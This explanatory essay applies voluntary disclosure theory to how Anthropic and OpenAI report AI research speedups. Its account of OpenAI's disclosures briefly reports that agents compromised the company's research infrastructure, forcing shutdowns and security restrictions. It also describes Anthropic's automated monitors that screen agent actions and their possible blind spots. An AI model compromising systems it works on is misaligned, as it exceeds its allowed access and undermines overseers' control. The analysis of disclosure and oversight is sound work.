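# Voluntary Disclosure Theory and What AI Developers Reveal About Their Research Speedups

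## What a research speedup is and who can see it

Voluntary disclosure theory is the study, within accounting and economics, of when firms release private information that no rule requires them to release. It dates from the late 1970s and usually deals with information such as profit forecasts or product quality. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now have a newer kind of private information, because they use those systems to do AI research and know more than outsiders about how much faster the research goes as a result.

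Disclosure is mandatory when a law or regulator requires it, and voluntary otherwise. Selective disclosure means releasing some figures while withholding others, or telling one audience something that another isn't told. A disclosure is verifiable when outsiders can check it, so the firm can withhold the figure but cannot lie about it. A developer that publishes the share of its code that AI writes, but not the time its researchers save, is disclosing voluntarily and selectively. The disclosure is not verifiable unless an auditor can inspect the code.

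### The definition and the bottleneck arithmetic

The research speedup is how many times faster a developer's AI research advances with AI help than it would without it. A speedup of 1 means no gain, and a speedup of 2 means the developer does a year's research in six months. Nobody observes how fast the same company would have advanced in the same month with the same staff and computers but no AI, so even the developer has to estimate the speedup. The direct method, a trial that compares work with and without AI, is becoming harder to run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged the data from its newest productivity trial unreliable, mainly because more and more programmers declined to join a study in which they might have to work without AI.

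Research is also a chain of different activities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI does not help equally with each, and the parts it helps least come to dominate. Suppose AI makes half of the work ten times faster and leaves the other half alone. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 units, so the whole goes 1/0.55 = 1.8 times faster. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k, then

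speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k),

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Making the AI half infinitely fast would raise the total only to 2.

The work people still do matters more as AI's share grows. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 5.3, and the 10% left to people takes up more than half of the remaining time. Making AI ten times faster again, for a factor of 100, raises the overall speedup only to 9.2. Moving another 5% of the total work from people to AI at that point raises it to 16.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same result in a growth model, where human-only tasks eventually determine the overall pace if their share shrinks too slowly.

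The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that the stages follow one another and that only working time counts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Writing the code faster does not shorten the run. Experiments also need computing power ("compute"), which AI assistance does not supply. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary by an AI safety group on a staff survey at the developer Anthropic, gives a rough way to allow for this. If AI help is worth as much as having every employee work four times faster, and experiment compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times faster. This assumes that research output depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on experiment compute to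 the power 0.45. The models themselves improve roughly 1.75 times faster (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3), because on Redwood's reckoning a third of their progress comes from bigger training runs.

The same company could therefore truthfully report 4 for its labour, 2.15 for its research or 1.75 for the progress of its models, but only 2.15 is the research speedup. The exponents are also one analyst's judgement. Redwood considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the 2.15 to 1.5 or 2.6.

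### Figures often quoted in its place

The share of code written by AI is the easiest figure to misread. When AI writes 90% of a developer's code, people write only one line in ten, but research need not be ten times faster, because programming is only part of it. If programming used to take 40% of researchers' time and now takes none, the speedup cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The additional code is also less valuable than the old code, since AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have paid a person to write. A post from Redwood Research gives this reason for guessing that engineers with 90% AI-written code were less than twice as productive as before. Code per engineer has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports such a figure but warns that it almost certainly overstates the true gain.

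Agent hours per human hour measure how long AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, run for each hour that a person works. An engineer who keeps twenty agents running throughout the workday scores twenty. This is closer to having twenty extra workers than to working twenty times faster, and Redwood Research rates a given multiple of workers as much less useful than the same multiple of speed. However many agents are running, an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it. The measure also includes hours that agents spend on work that people later discard.

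A task success rate is of little use for estimating a speedup unless one also knows how much time delegation and failure take. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds half the time and the person otherwise does the task from scratch, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours, a speedup of 1.6 times. If briefing and checking take two hours, the same success rate gives no speedup. Success rates also depend on which tasks people choose to delegate.

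AI research automation, the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do or lead, is a different quantity from the speedup, although it sounds the most similar. If AI fully takes over a quarter of the work people already do, the formula gives a speedup of 1/0.75, or about 1.3. If that quarter is instead work that nobody would otherwise have done, the speedup may be close to 1. If AI also assists with the remaining three-quarters, the speedup may be well above 1.3. Chan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI does nearly all the work, but one activity, such as setting research direction, still has to wait for a person. Automation is then very high, but progress is no faster. When AI takes over that last activity, progress could jump even though the automation share barely changes.

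Staff estimates of their own output depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording, and made them 3 times as fast. Some of the gap arises because AI changes what people work on. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her main project without AI, and 10 hours getting AI to build dashboards that would have taken her 100 hours by hand. Repeating that week without AI would take 130 hours, so she is 3.25 times as fast. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboards and spent all 40 hours on the project. If the dashboards are worth as much to her as 20 hours of project work, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours of project work to 50, a factor of 1.25. Value is the better guide to the research speedup, though people find it harder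 to judge, and their answers to either question can be wrong.

The remaining measure, the pace of capability progress, compares this year with an earlier year rather than with the same year without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, with the change in pace falling in April 2024. That is roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and a new training method can speed up progress just as AI assistance can. A real speedup could also fail to show up in this measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that if new ideas are getting harder to find, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its old pace.

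Separating the causes takes evidence from inside the developer, and the best attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so its own contribution is a speedup of 1.8 times. This is relative to an earlier period in which AI was already helping somewhat. The estimate of the pace is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

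### What outsiders can measure

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI research automation and its effects, and rate how sensitive a company would find each one. None of them is the research speedup itself. The table sorts the metrics by where the data are held.

| Where the data lie | Metrics, with the sensitivity that Chan and colleagues assign |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can run tests or work from published results | AI performance on research tasks (low); trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams (low to moderate); tests for misaligned behaviour (low to moderate); yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score (low to moderate) |
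| Outsiders can make partial estimates from public sources | Number and performance of researchers (moderate to high); division of compute between uses (high) |
| The company must supply the data | Staff views on productivity (low); researchers' use of time (low to moderate); tests of whether oversight catches sabotage (low to moderate); compute as a share of research spending (moderate); defects in AI-made work (moderate to high); incidents of AI subverting research (moderate to high); lists of what AI may do without approval (moderate to high); use of AI in high-stakes decisions (high) |

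Partial estimates of a company's research headcount and compute use are weak evidence of its research speedup. Outsiders can count researchers from sources such as LinkedIn, but headcount may hold steady or even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while some steps still need them. Outsiders can also infer compute budgets from spending, but not the detailed split between uses, including the share that goes to the company's own research agents, which matters most here.

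Tests have a different gap because outsiders can usually run them only on models a company has released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. In his view, adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the most useful records, such as internal productivity data and logs of code changes, belong to the developers. METR saw many such records at Anthropic, but its researchers and Anthropic's own were still unsure how to interpret much of the material.

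The sensitivity ratings may help predict what companies will volunteer. Chan and colleagues expect firms to publish good results on low-sensitivity metrics for marketing and recruitment, but warn that firms may not publish weak benchmark results. They give the highest sensitivity rating to division of compute, which would tell outsiders more about what a developer is doing. In 2024, many developers stopped publishing even the compute used for their main training runs.

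### Who would use a true figure

Investors would use the speedup to value a developer's research budget. A speedup of 2 suggests that research spending brings better models sooner, while a speedup of 1.1 suggests that heavy spending on internal AI has brought little return so far. Investors would also want rivals' figures, since a speedup that every developer has gives none of them a lead. These figures matter to investors now, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

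Rivals would learn from a disclosed speedup figure whether they are behind and whether to move compute from paying customers to their own research agents. The figure alone might help them only a little, but they would benefit much more from the evidence behind it, such as which methods work and where the bottlenecks are. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative when it published the assessment, saying the information could speed up other developers.

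Regulators would use a research speedup figure to judge how much time they have. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to collect data on research automation to detect the onset of an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. A high and rising figure could lead a regulator to demand stronger safeguards or limit how far capabilities may increase in a given period, while a low one would support waiting. For now, regulators have to plan for both because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree on whether automation will dramatically accelerate progress.

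Staff know their own work well but know much less about the company-wide total. A high figure may attract researchers who want the best tools and worry those who expect the tools to take over their jobs. Employees concerned about safety could use it to argue for slowing down. Members of the public would use it to judge how soon AI will change their work and the risks they face, which would help them plan their careers and decide how to vote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cites visibility for the public, outside evaluators and governments as the reason for releasing such measures.

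These audiences give a developer reasons both to overstate and to understate the figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that researchers at the leading developers have incentives to play up AI's contribution to their work. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation for fear of government intervention. One company can have both incentives at once, since a figure it publishes for investors also reaches the regulator.

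## What AI developers have published about their own speedups

Anthropic published a study of AI use among its own staff in December 2025, and OpenAI published a detailed account of AI use in its research organisation in September 2026. Both companies have since published more figures. Most of the figures from both companies are proxies, such as code output, task success and staff estimates, that people often mistake for the research speedup itself. The two companies rarely measure the same thing in the same way.

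### Anthropic's staff surveys and code counts

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and usage data from Claude Code, a coding agent built on the company's AI model, Claude. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the same figures were 28% and 20% a year earlier. Answers varied widely, and 14% of respondents reported that Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

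When Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, the number of code changes each engineer merged per day rose by 67%, which the company took as rough support for the 50% gain that employees reported in its survey. The support is fairly weak, because respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, or about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27), would not have happened without Claude. This extra work included dashboards and small repairs, which inflate a count of merged changes.

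The study has other caveats. Some staff spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or clean up its code. Anthropic could not tell what people did with the time they saved. It also cited an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion was based mainly on a much smaller survey, of 16 staff, because the model had become too capable for most of the relevant tests.

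The figures for code had grown much larger by June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic considers this count conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include files generated by other software. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

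Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the same multiple relative to the whole period from 2021 to 2025. The comparison with 2024 is cleaner because output per engineer was flat until the end of that year and then began to climb, so a baseline that includes 2025 should give a smaller multiple. Anthropic also said that human review of this code had become a new bottleneck.

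The essay's measures of quality rely on Claude to grade Claude's work. A Claude judge counted a Claude Code session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and had a Claude judge compare each model's next step with the person's. The judge rated the best model of April 2026 above the person 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic acknowledged that choosing moments when the person had gone off course favours the models. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

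The essay's closest figure to a speedup comes from a staff poll. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The wording should exclude most of the work that staff would have skipped without AI, but Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The result is also not directly comparable with the figure of 1.5 from the earlier survey, which included product staff and asked about productivity more generally.

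Even if staff output really had quadrupled, the research speedup would be uncertain. In a passage that Redwood Research quotes, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood takes this to mean a fortyfold gain in staff output, but guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. If progress grows as a fixed power of staff output and a fortyfold gain is needed to double it, a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times faster (4^0.188), compared with 1.75 times by Redwood's own method.

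By early November, Anthropic was much closer to a doubling by its own account. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company's statement in its stock prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR published its heavily redacted assessment of the company the same week.

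### Anthropic's September measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic released three measurements: how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "leading" a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. "Collaboration" means doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since that total includes the 26%, people closely directed Claude in roughly two-thirds of the work. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

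To produce these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then examined how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader rated each task on Epoch AI's scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Both steps therefore relied on Anthropic's own model. If the grader tended to rate AI work that staff closely directed as lightly supervised, the 26% figure would be too high even if the 90% figure were right.

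IT之家 reports that Anthropic put Claude's share at under 1% in February. Huamani gives a starting share of zero in February, and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives 1% in March. These figures are compatible allowing for rounding, and all three accounts place almost the entire rise within about six months.

The oversight figures cover the roughly 30,000 agents that were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated system screens each action before an agent takes it. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions, according to KSL. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person, IT之家 reports. The low rate of blocking could mean that the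 agents seldom attempt anything harmful or that the screening misses many harmful actions.

Anthropic reported that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. The company called these figures conservative because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. It also cautioned that the share does not measure its whole effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. Chan and colleagues expected companies to find this kind of figure most sensitive.

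Anthropic said it would publish the measurements regularly and urged other developers to release similar ones, using a public method so people could compare them. It expects its own numbers to change if developers agree to slow down. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations enough access to monitor the figures from inside the company.

### OpenAI's research acceleration posts

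OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, begins with how much the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reads the median on OpenAI's chart as close to zero in February and about $150 in June. Willison's best guess is that the steep climb from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the climb may reflect a higher price per request rather than more requests.

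OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI counts anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most agent use. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what AI can do for businesses, later repeated the 3.1 figure.

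An AI classifier judged whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people still steered much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the rates if agents fail more often on work that is hard to judge.

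The post also reports that in August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours. Agents produced more output in every category of research work, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of that output. OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but gave no number for the overall speedup, and warned that progress would probably not rise as fast as the individual metrics.

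The post also contains some unflattering material. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it placed further security restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss.

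OpenAI said it wanted to inform the public and "encourage a norm of public disclosure". It went further than Anthropic's request to other developers, arguing that companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human work. It promised to keep disclosing its own progress without such a rule, as far as protecting security and proprietary information allowed. Some of its staff were unsure how much to reveal. In a LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*, one employee asked readers which graphs had done more harm than good, while another asked other AI companies to publish too.

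The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared on 18 November. It covers researchers' use of time, their views on AI, the cost of agents relative to human labour, and a capability index. The median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

The most widely reported figures were again success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These rates are not directly comparable with September's, which used a looser standard under which a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in. The rate also varied by type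 of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Grendel1209, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reads the November charts as showing that lines of code per contributor rose roughly eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled out (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026). The commenter argues that this counts against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because two companies with models of similar quality should see similar gains. The argument has some force, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. Researchers short of compute might run the same number of experiments and choose them better, or run fewer and larger ones.

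### The two companies compared

The table shows which kinds of figure Anthropic and OpenAI have reported. It does not cover Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX's xAI or the leading Chinese developers, which may also have published information about their own research.

| Kind of figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 times the 2024 level per engineer (second quarter of 2026) | About 8 times higher per contributor, on Grendel1209's reading (November 2026) |
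| Staff views | Median estimate of 4 times the output (March 2026) | Researchers' perspectives on AI use (November 2026) |
| Task success | 76% on the most open-ended tasks (May 2026) | 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks (October 2026) |
| Amount of agent use | About 30,000 agents at any one time (August 2026) | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August 2026) |
| AI's part in research | Claude leads 26% of all the work (August 2026) | Agents' output by type of research work (January to August 2026) |
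| Compute | 6% of research compute goes to safety (July 2026) | Shifts between classes of model (August 2026) |
| Experiments per researcher | None in the publications above | Record high in August 2026, then little growth on Grendel1209's reading |
| Overall pace | Statements about how near it is to a doubling | "Meaningfully accelerating", without a number (September 2026) |

Anthropic and OpenAI both report figures on code output, staff views, task success and agent use, but even these are hard to compare. Anthropic's 76% task success rate and OpenAI's 46% both exclude work that a person had to correct or help with, but Anthropic grades tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI grades them by how long they would take a person. Anthropic's higher rate is therefore not evidence that its agents are better.

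Figures that cover a company's research as a whole are much rarer. Of the two companies, only Anthropic has estimated what share of all its research and development AI leads, or what share of its research compute goes to safety. Numbers for the research speedup itself are the rarest. *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's September post both say that AI is speeding up research, but neither gives an overall multiple.

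## Why silence should be read as bad news

One of the earliest results in voluntary disclosure theory implies that investors should take the lack of an overall speedup figure in Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts as bad news. If they do, a firm with a checkable figure publishes even a mediocre one, because investors would assume something worse if the firm kept quiet. Economists call this process unravelling.

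*Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) contains an early version of the result, from a study of company takeovers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) extends it to a seller who knows more about a product than buyers do. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer.

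### The argument in numbers

Suppose a developer's research speedup is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, and only the developer knows the figure. For simplicity, investors pay a price equal to the speedup they expect. The developer can publish its true figure or say nothing.

If investors read nothing into silence, they value a silent developer at the average, 2. Every developer above 2 then gains by publishing. Investors who realise this know that a silent developer must be between 1 and 2, so they value it at 1.5. Developers between 1.5 and 2 then gain by publishing too, and the value of silence falls to 1.25, then 1.125. After n rounds silence is worth 1 + 1/2ⁿ, which is about 1.001 after ten rounds. Eventually, only a developer with no speedup loses nothing by staying silent.

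Both sides can work through these rounds of reasoning before anyone publishes. The starting point doesn't matter either. In his Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith uses the example of students whose grades run from 2.0 to 4.0, and begins by supposing that only those above 3.8 reveal them. Similarly, suppose an investor at first expects only developers above 2.8 to publish. The investor then values silence at 1.9, so every developer above 1.9 publishes, and in the next round the value of silence falls to 1.45.

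A more compact version of the argument uses the disclosure threshold, the speedup at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If the threshold is T, silent developers have speedups between 1 and T. With all speedups equally likely, their average is (1 + T)/2. A developer at the threshold is indifferent only if T = (1 + T)/2, and the only solution is T = 1. The argument also works for any other continuous distribution, because the average of the figures below a threshold is lower than the threshold, so a developer just below it always gains by publishing.

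Milgrom's proof does not use the rounds. A developer can always get its true value by publishing, so investors never undervalue a developer. Investors who reason correctly are also right on average, so they cannot overvalue some developers without undervaluing others. They must therefore value every developer correctly.

Grossman applies the same reasoning to vague statements. In his example, a seller offers closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. A buyer who reads that a box holds at least six should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. By this logic, readers should assume that a developer reporting a speedup of "between 1.4 and 2.2" achieved only 1.4. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for doubled progress would likewise lead investors to conclude that it had not yet done so. The rule assumes that the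 seller knows exactly how many apples are in the box, so it is too harsh on a developer that gives a range because it is unsure.

Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer has five equally reliable estimates of its speedup (2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.2), but readers will consider only two. It publishes 2.6 and 2.2. A careless reader averages them to get 2.4, while a careful one assumes that the three missing estimates are 2.2 or lower. The average of all five is 1.86. Readers could treat the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose similarly, and suspect that those a company leaves out are less flattering than those it reports. This inference is weaker because the metrics measure different things and some are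 more sensitive than others.

Grossman's result holds even for a single seller with no track record, which matters in an industry with few leading developers and no long history of speedup figures. If unravelling works, a law against lying is enough to get developers to disclose their figures, and a law requiring disclosure adds almost nothing. OpenAI has proposed making companies publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. At least as a way of informing investors, that makes sense only if one of the argument's assumptions fails.

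### What the argument assumes

In the example, the act of disclosing does not harm the developer. If rivals could use the figure against it, a developer whose figure was only slightly above what outsiders would infer from silence would keep quiet, and the unravelling would stop partway. The theory of proprietary costs starts from this possibility.

This reasoning also depends on investors knowing that the developer has a figure, just as Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. But a research speedup is hard to estimate, even from inside the company. If investors think a silent developer may not have measured its speedup, they cannot assume the worst, and a developer with a low figure can stay silent and pass for one that has none. Economists call this case uncertain information endowment.

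Both Grossman and Milgrom assume that disclosures are verifiable, either because the buyer can check them or because the law punishes false ones. If they weren't, a developer with a speedup of 1.2 could announce a speedup of 3. The announcement would be cheap talk, a statement that a developer can make freely and nobody can check, and it might be worth no more than silence.

In the example, everyone who reads the figure wants it to be high. But a regulator might respond to a speedup of 3 with an investigation or new restrictions, which would give the developers with the highest figures the most reason to hide them. The losses a firm expects from such a reaction are called political costs. When investors and regulators read the same figure, the developer has to weigh their likely reactions against each other.

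The simple model also assumes that the developer cares only about what investors pay today. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for keeping quiet. OpenAI may have had the first motive when it described how its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

Finally, readers have to draw the right inference from silence. Suppose a share s of investors never becomes suspicious and always values a silent developer at 2, while the rest reason correctly, and the price is the average of what they all think. The threshold then satisfies

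T = 2s + (1 − s)(1 + T)/2,

so T = (1 + 3s)/(1 + s). With no trusting investors, T is 1 and everyone publishes. If a quarter of investors are trusting, T is 1.4 and a fifth of developers stay silent. Investors value those developers at 1.4, although their true average is 1.2. If half are trusting, T rises to about 1.67 and a third of developers stay silent. Suspicious investors might narrow the gap by betting against overpriced companies, but the general public has no such corrective.

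### How people read silence in practice

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed, so they could tell whether a failure to disclose came from the senders' reasoning or the receivers'.

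Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but without repeated feedback many were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders with bad news had good reason to withhold it.

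A player who repeatedly learns the truth after guessing too high can become more suspicious. People who read about AI research speedups, like the experiment's more trusting receivers, rarely get that feedback. METR's assessment of Anthropic is one of the few times they have had even a good estimate of the true figure.

Restaurants offer a test outside the laboratory. In October 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades from A to D and let each restaurant decide whether to have its grade posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, collected the results of about 65,000 routine inspections under the new system. Conditions for unravelling were unusually good because inspectors determined the grades and posting was free. The county's website also showed "not participating" beside any restaurant that declined, so customers could see that the restaurant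 had chosen not to post its grade.

Restaurants still agreed to post their grades in only 58% of inspections, and the share fell slightly over the first 18 months. Those with an A were the most likely to post, followed by those with a B, then those with a C or D. But 49% of the restaurants that declined would have received an A, so a customer who assumed that every silent restaurant deserved a D would have badly misjudged about half of them.

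Part of the explanation may be that restaurants had to decide whether to post before the inspection, when they could not be certain of their grade. The county also published the detailed results either way, so a determined customer could work out a missing grade with one more click and some arithmetic. Neither point easily explains why, among the A restaurants, those with the best inspection histories and Yelp reviews were less likely to post than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues conclude that the best restaurants were countersignalling, or staying silent to set themselves apart from middling competitors eager to prove themselves. They compare it to economics professors who leave their titles out of their voicemail greetings.

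An AI developer with the most admired models could do the same and leave speedup figures to companies that still need to prove themselves. But Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading developers, publish a good deal about their internal use of AI, so they do not fit the pattern well.

Food businesses in England come closer to the textbook prediction. They receive a hygiene rating from 0 to 5 and, unlike those in Wales and Northern Ireland, do not have to display it. Food Safety News' *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores* (2020) reports that almost three-quarters of businesses rated 5 displayed their rating, compared with 45% of those rated 4, 31% of those rated 3 and a quarter of those rated 0 to 2. Food Safety News' *Upward trend of hygiene rating display continues in England* (2025) reports that the overall display rate had risen to 72% by late 2024, the highest since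 monitoring began in 2011. However, a Food Standards Agency audit found that only 18% of low-rated businesses displayed a rating.

Businesses with higher ratings are more likely to display them, but the unravelling stops early, since more than half of the businesses with a good rating of 4 did not display it. The 2020 figures also show roughly how much a missing sticker should worry a customer. Suppose a street has 90 businesses rated 5 and 10 rated 0 to 2, and that exactly three-quarters of the first group and one-quarter of the second display their ratings. About 22 of the good businesses and 7 or 8 of the bad ones then show nothing. A business without a sticker therefore has a 25% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for the street as a whole. That is bad news, but far from the worst case that strict unravelling would suggest.

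Salad dressings showed a similar pattern before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States. Bederson and colleagues cite a study by Mathios, who found that many low-fat dressings carried a label and most fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, so a shopper could not use the missing label to tell a moderately fatty dressing from a very fatty one.

### Whether readers notice a missing speedup

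Customers in Maricopa County could see the words "not participating". A developer that publishes figures about its research but leaves out the speedup gives no such notice. OpenAI's September post reported success rates, spending on agents and several other measures, and a newcomer to the subject would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing. The proxies make the gap harder to see, because someone who believes that 90% AI-written code means research goes ten times faster won't notice that the speedup is missing, and will credit the company with a speedup far above 3, the top of the example's range.

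Specialists can interpret silence better because they have known since November 2026, from METR's work at Anthropic, that an evaluator with access to internal records can produce a rough estimate of the speedup. Another large developer could presumably commission a similar estimate, so its silence is more informative than it was a year earlier, though it may still lack a figure it trusts.

Strict unravelling would still mislead specialists, because it implies a speedup of 1 for every silent developer, including companies whose models and coding agents are about as good as those of developers that report large gains. Similar tools probably bring broadly similar benefits, and the silent companies probably have other reasons for keeping quiet. A specialist should start from what is publicly known about a developer's models and then ask how much more likely silence would be if its speedup were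 low than if it were high.

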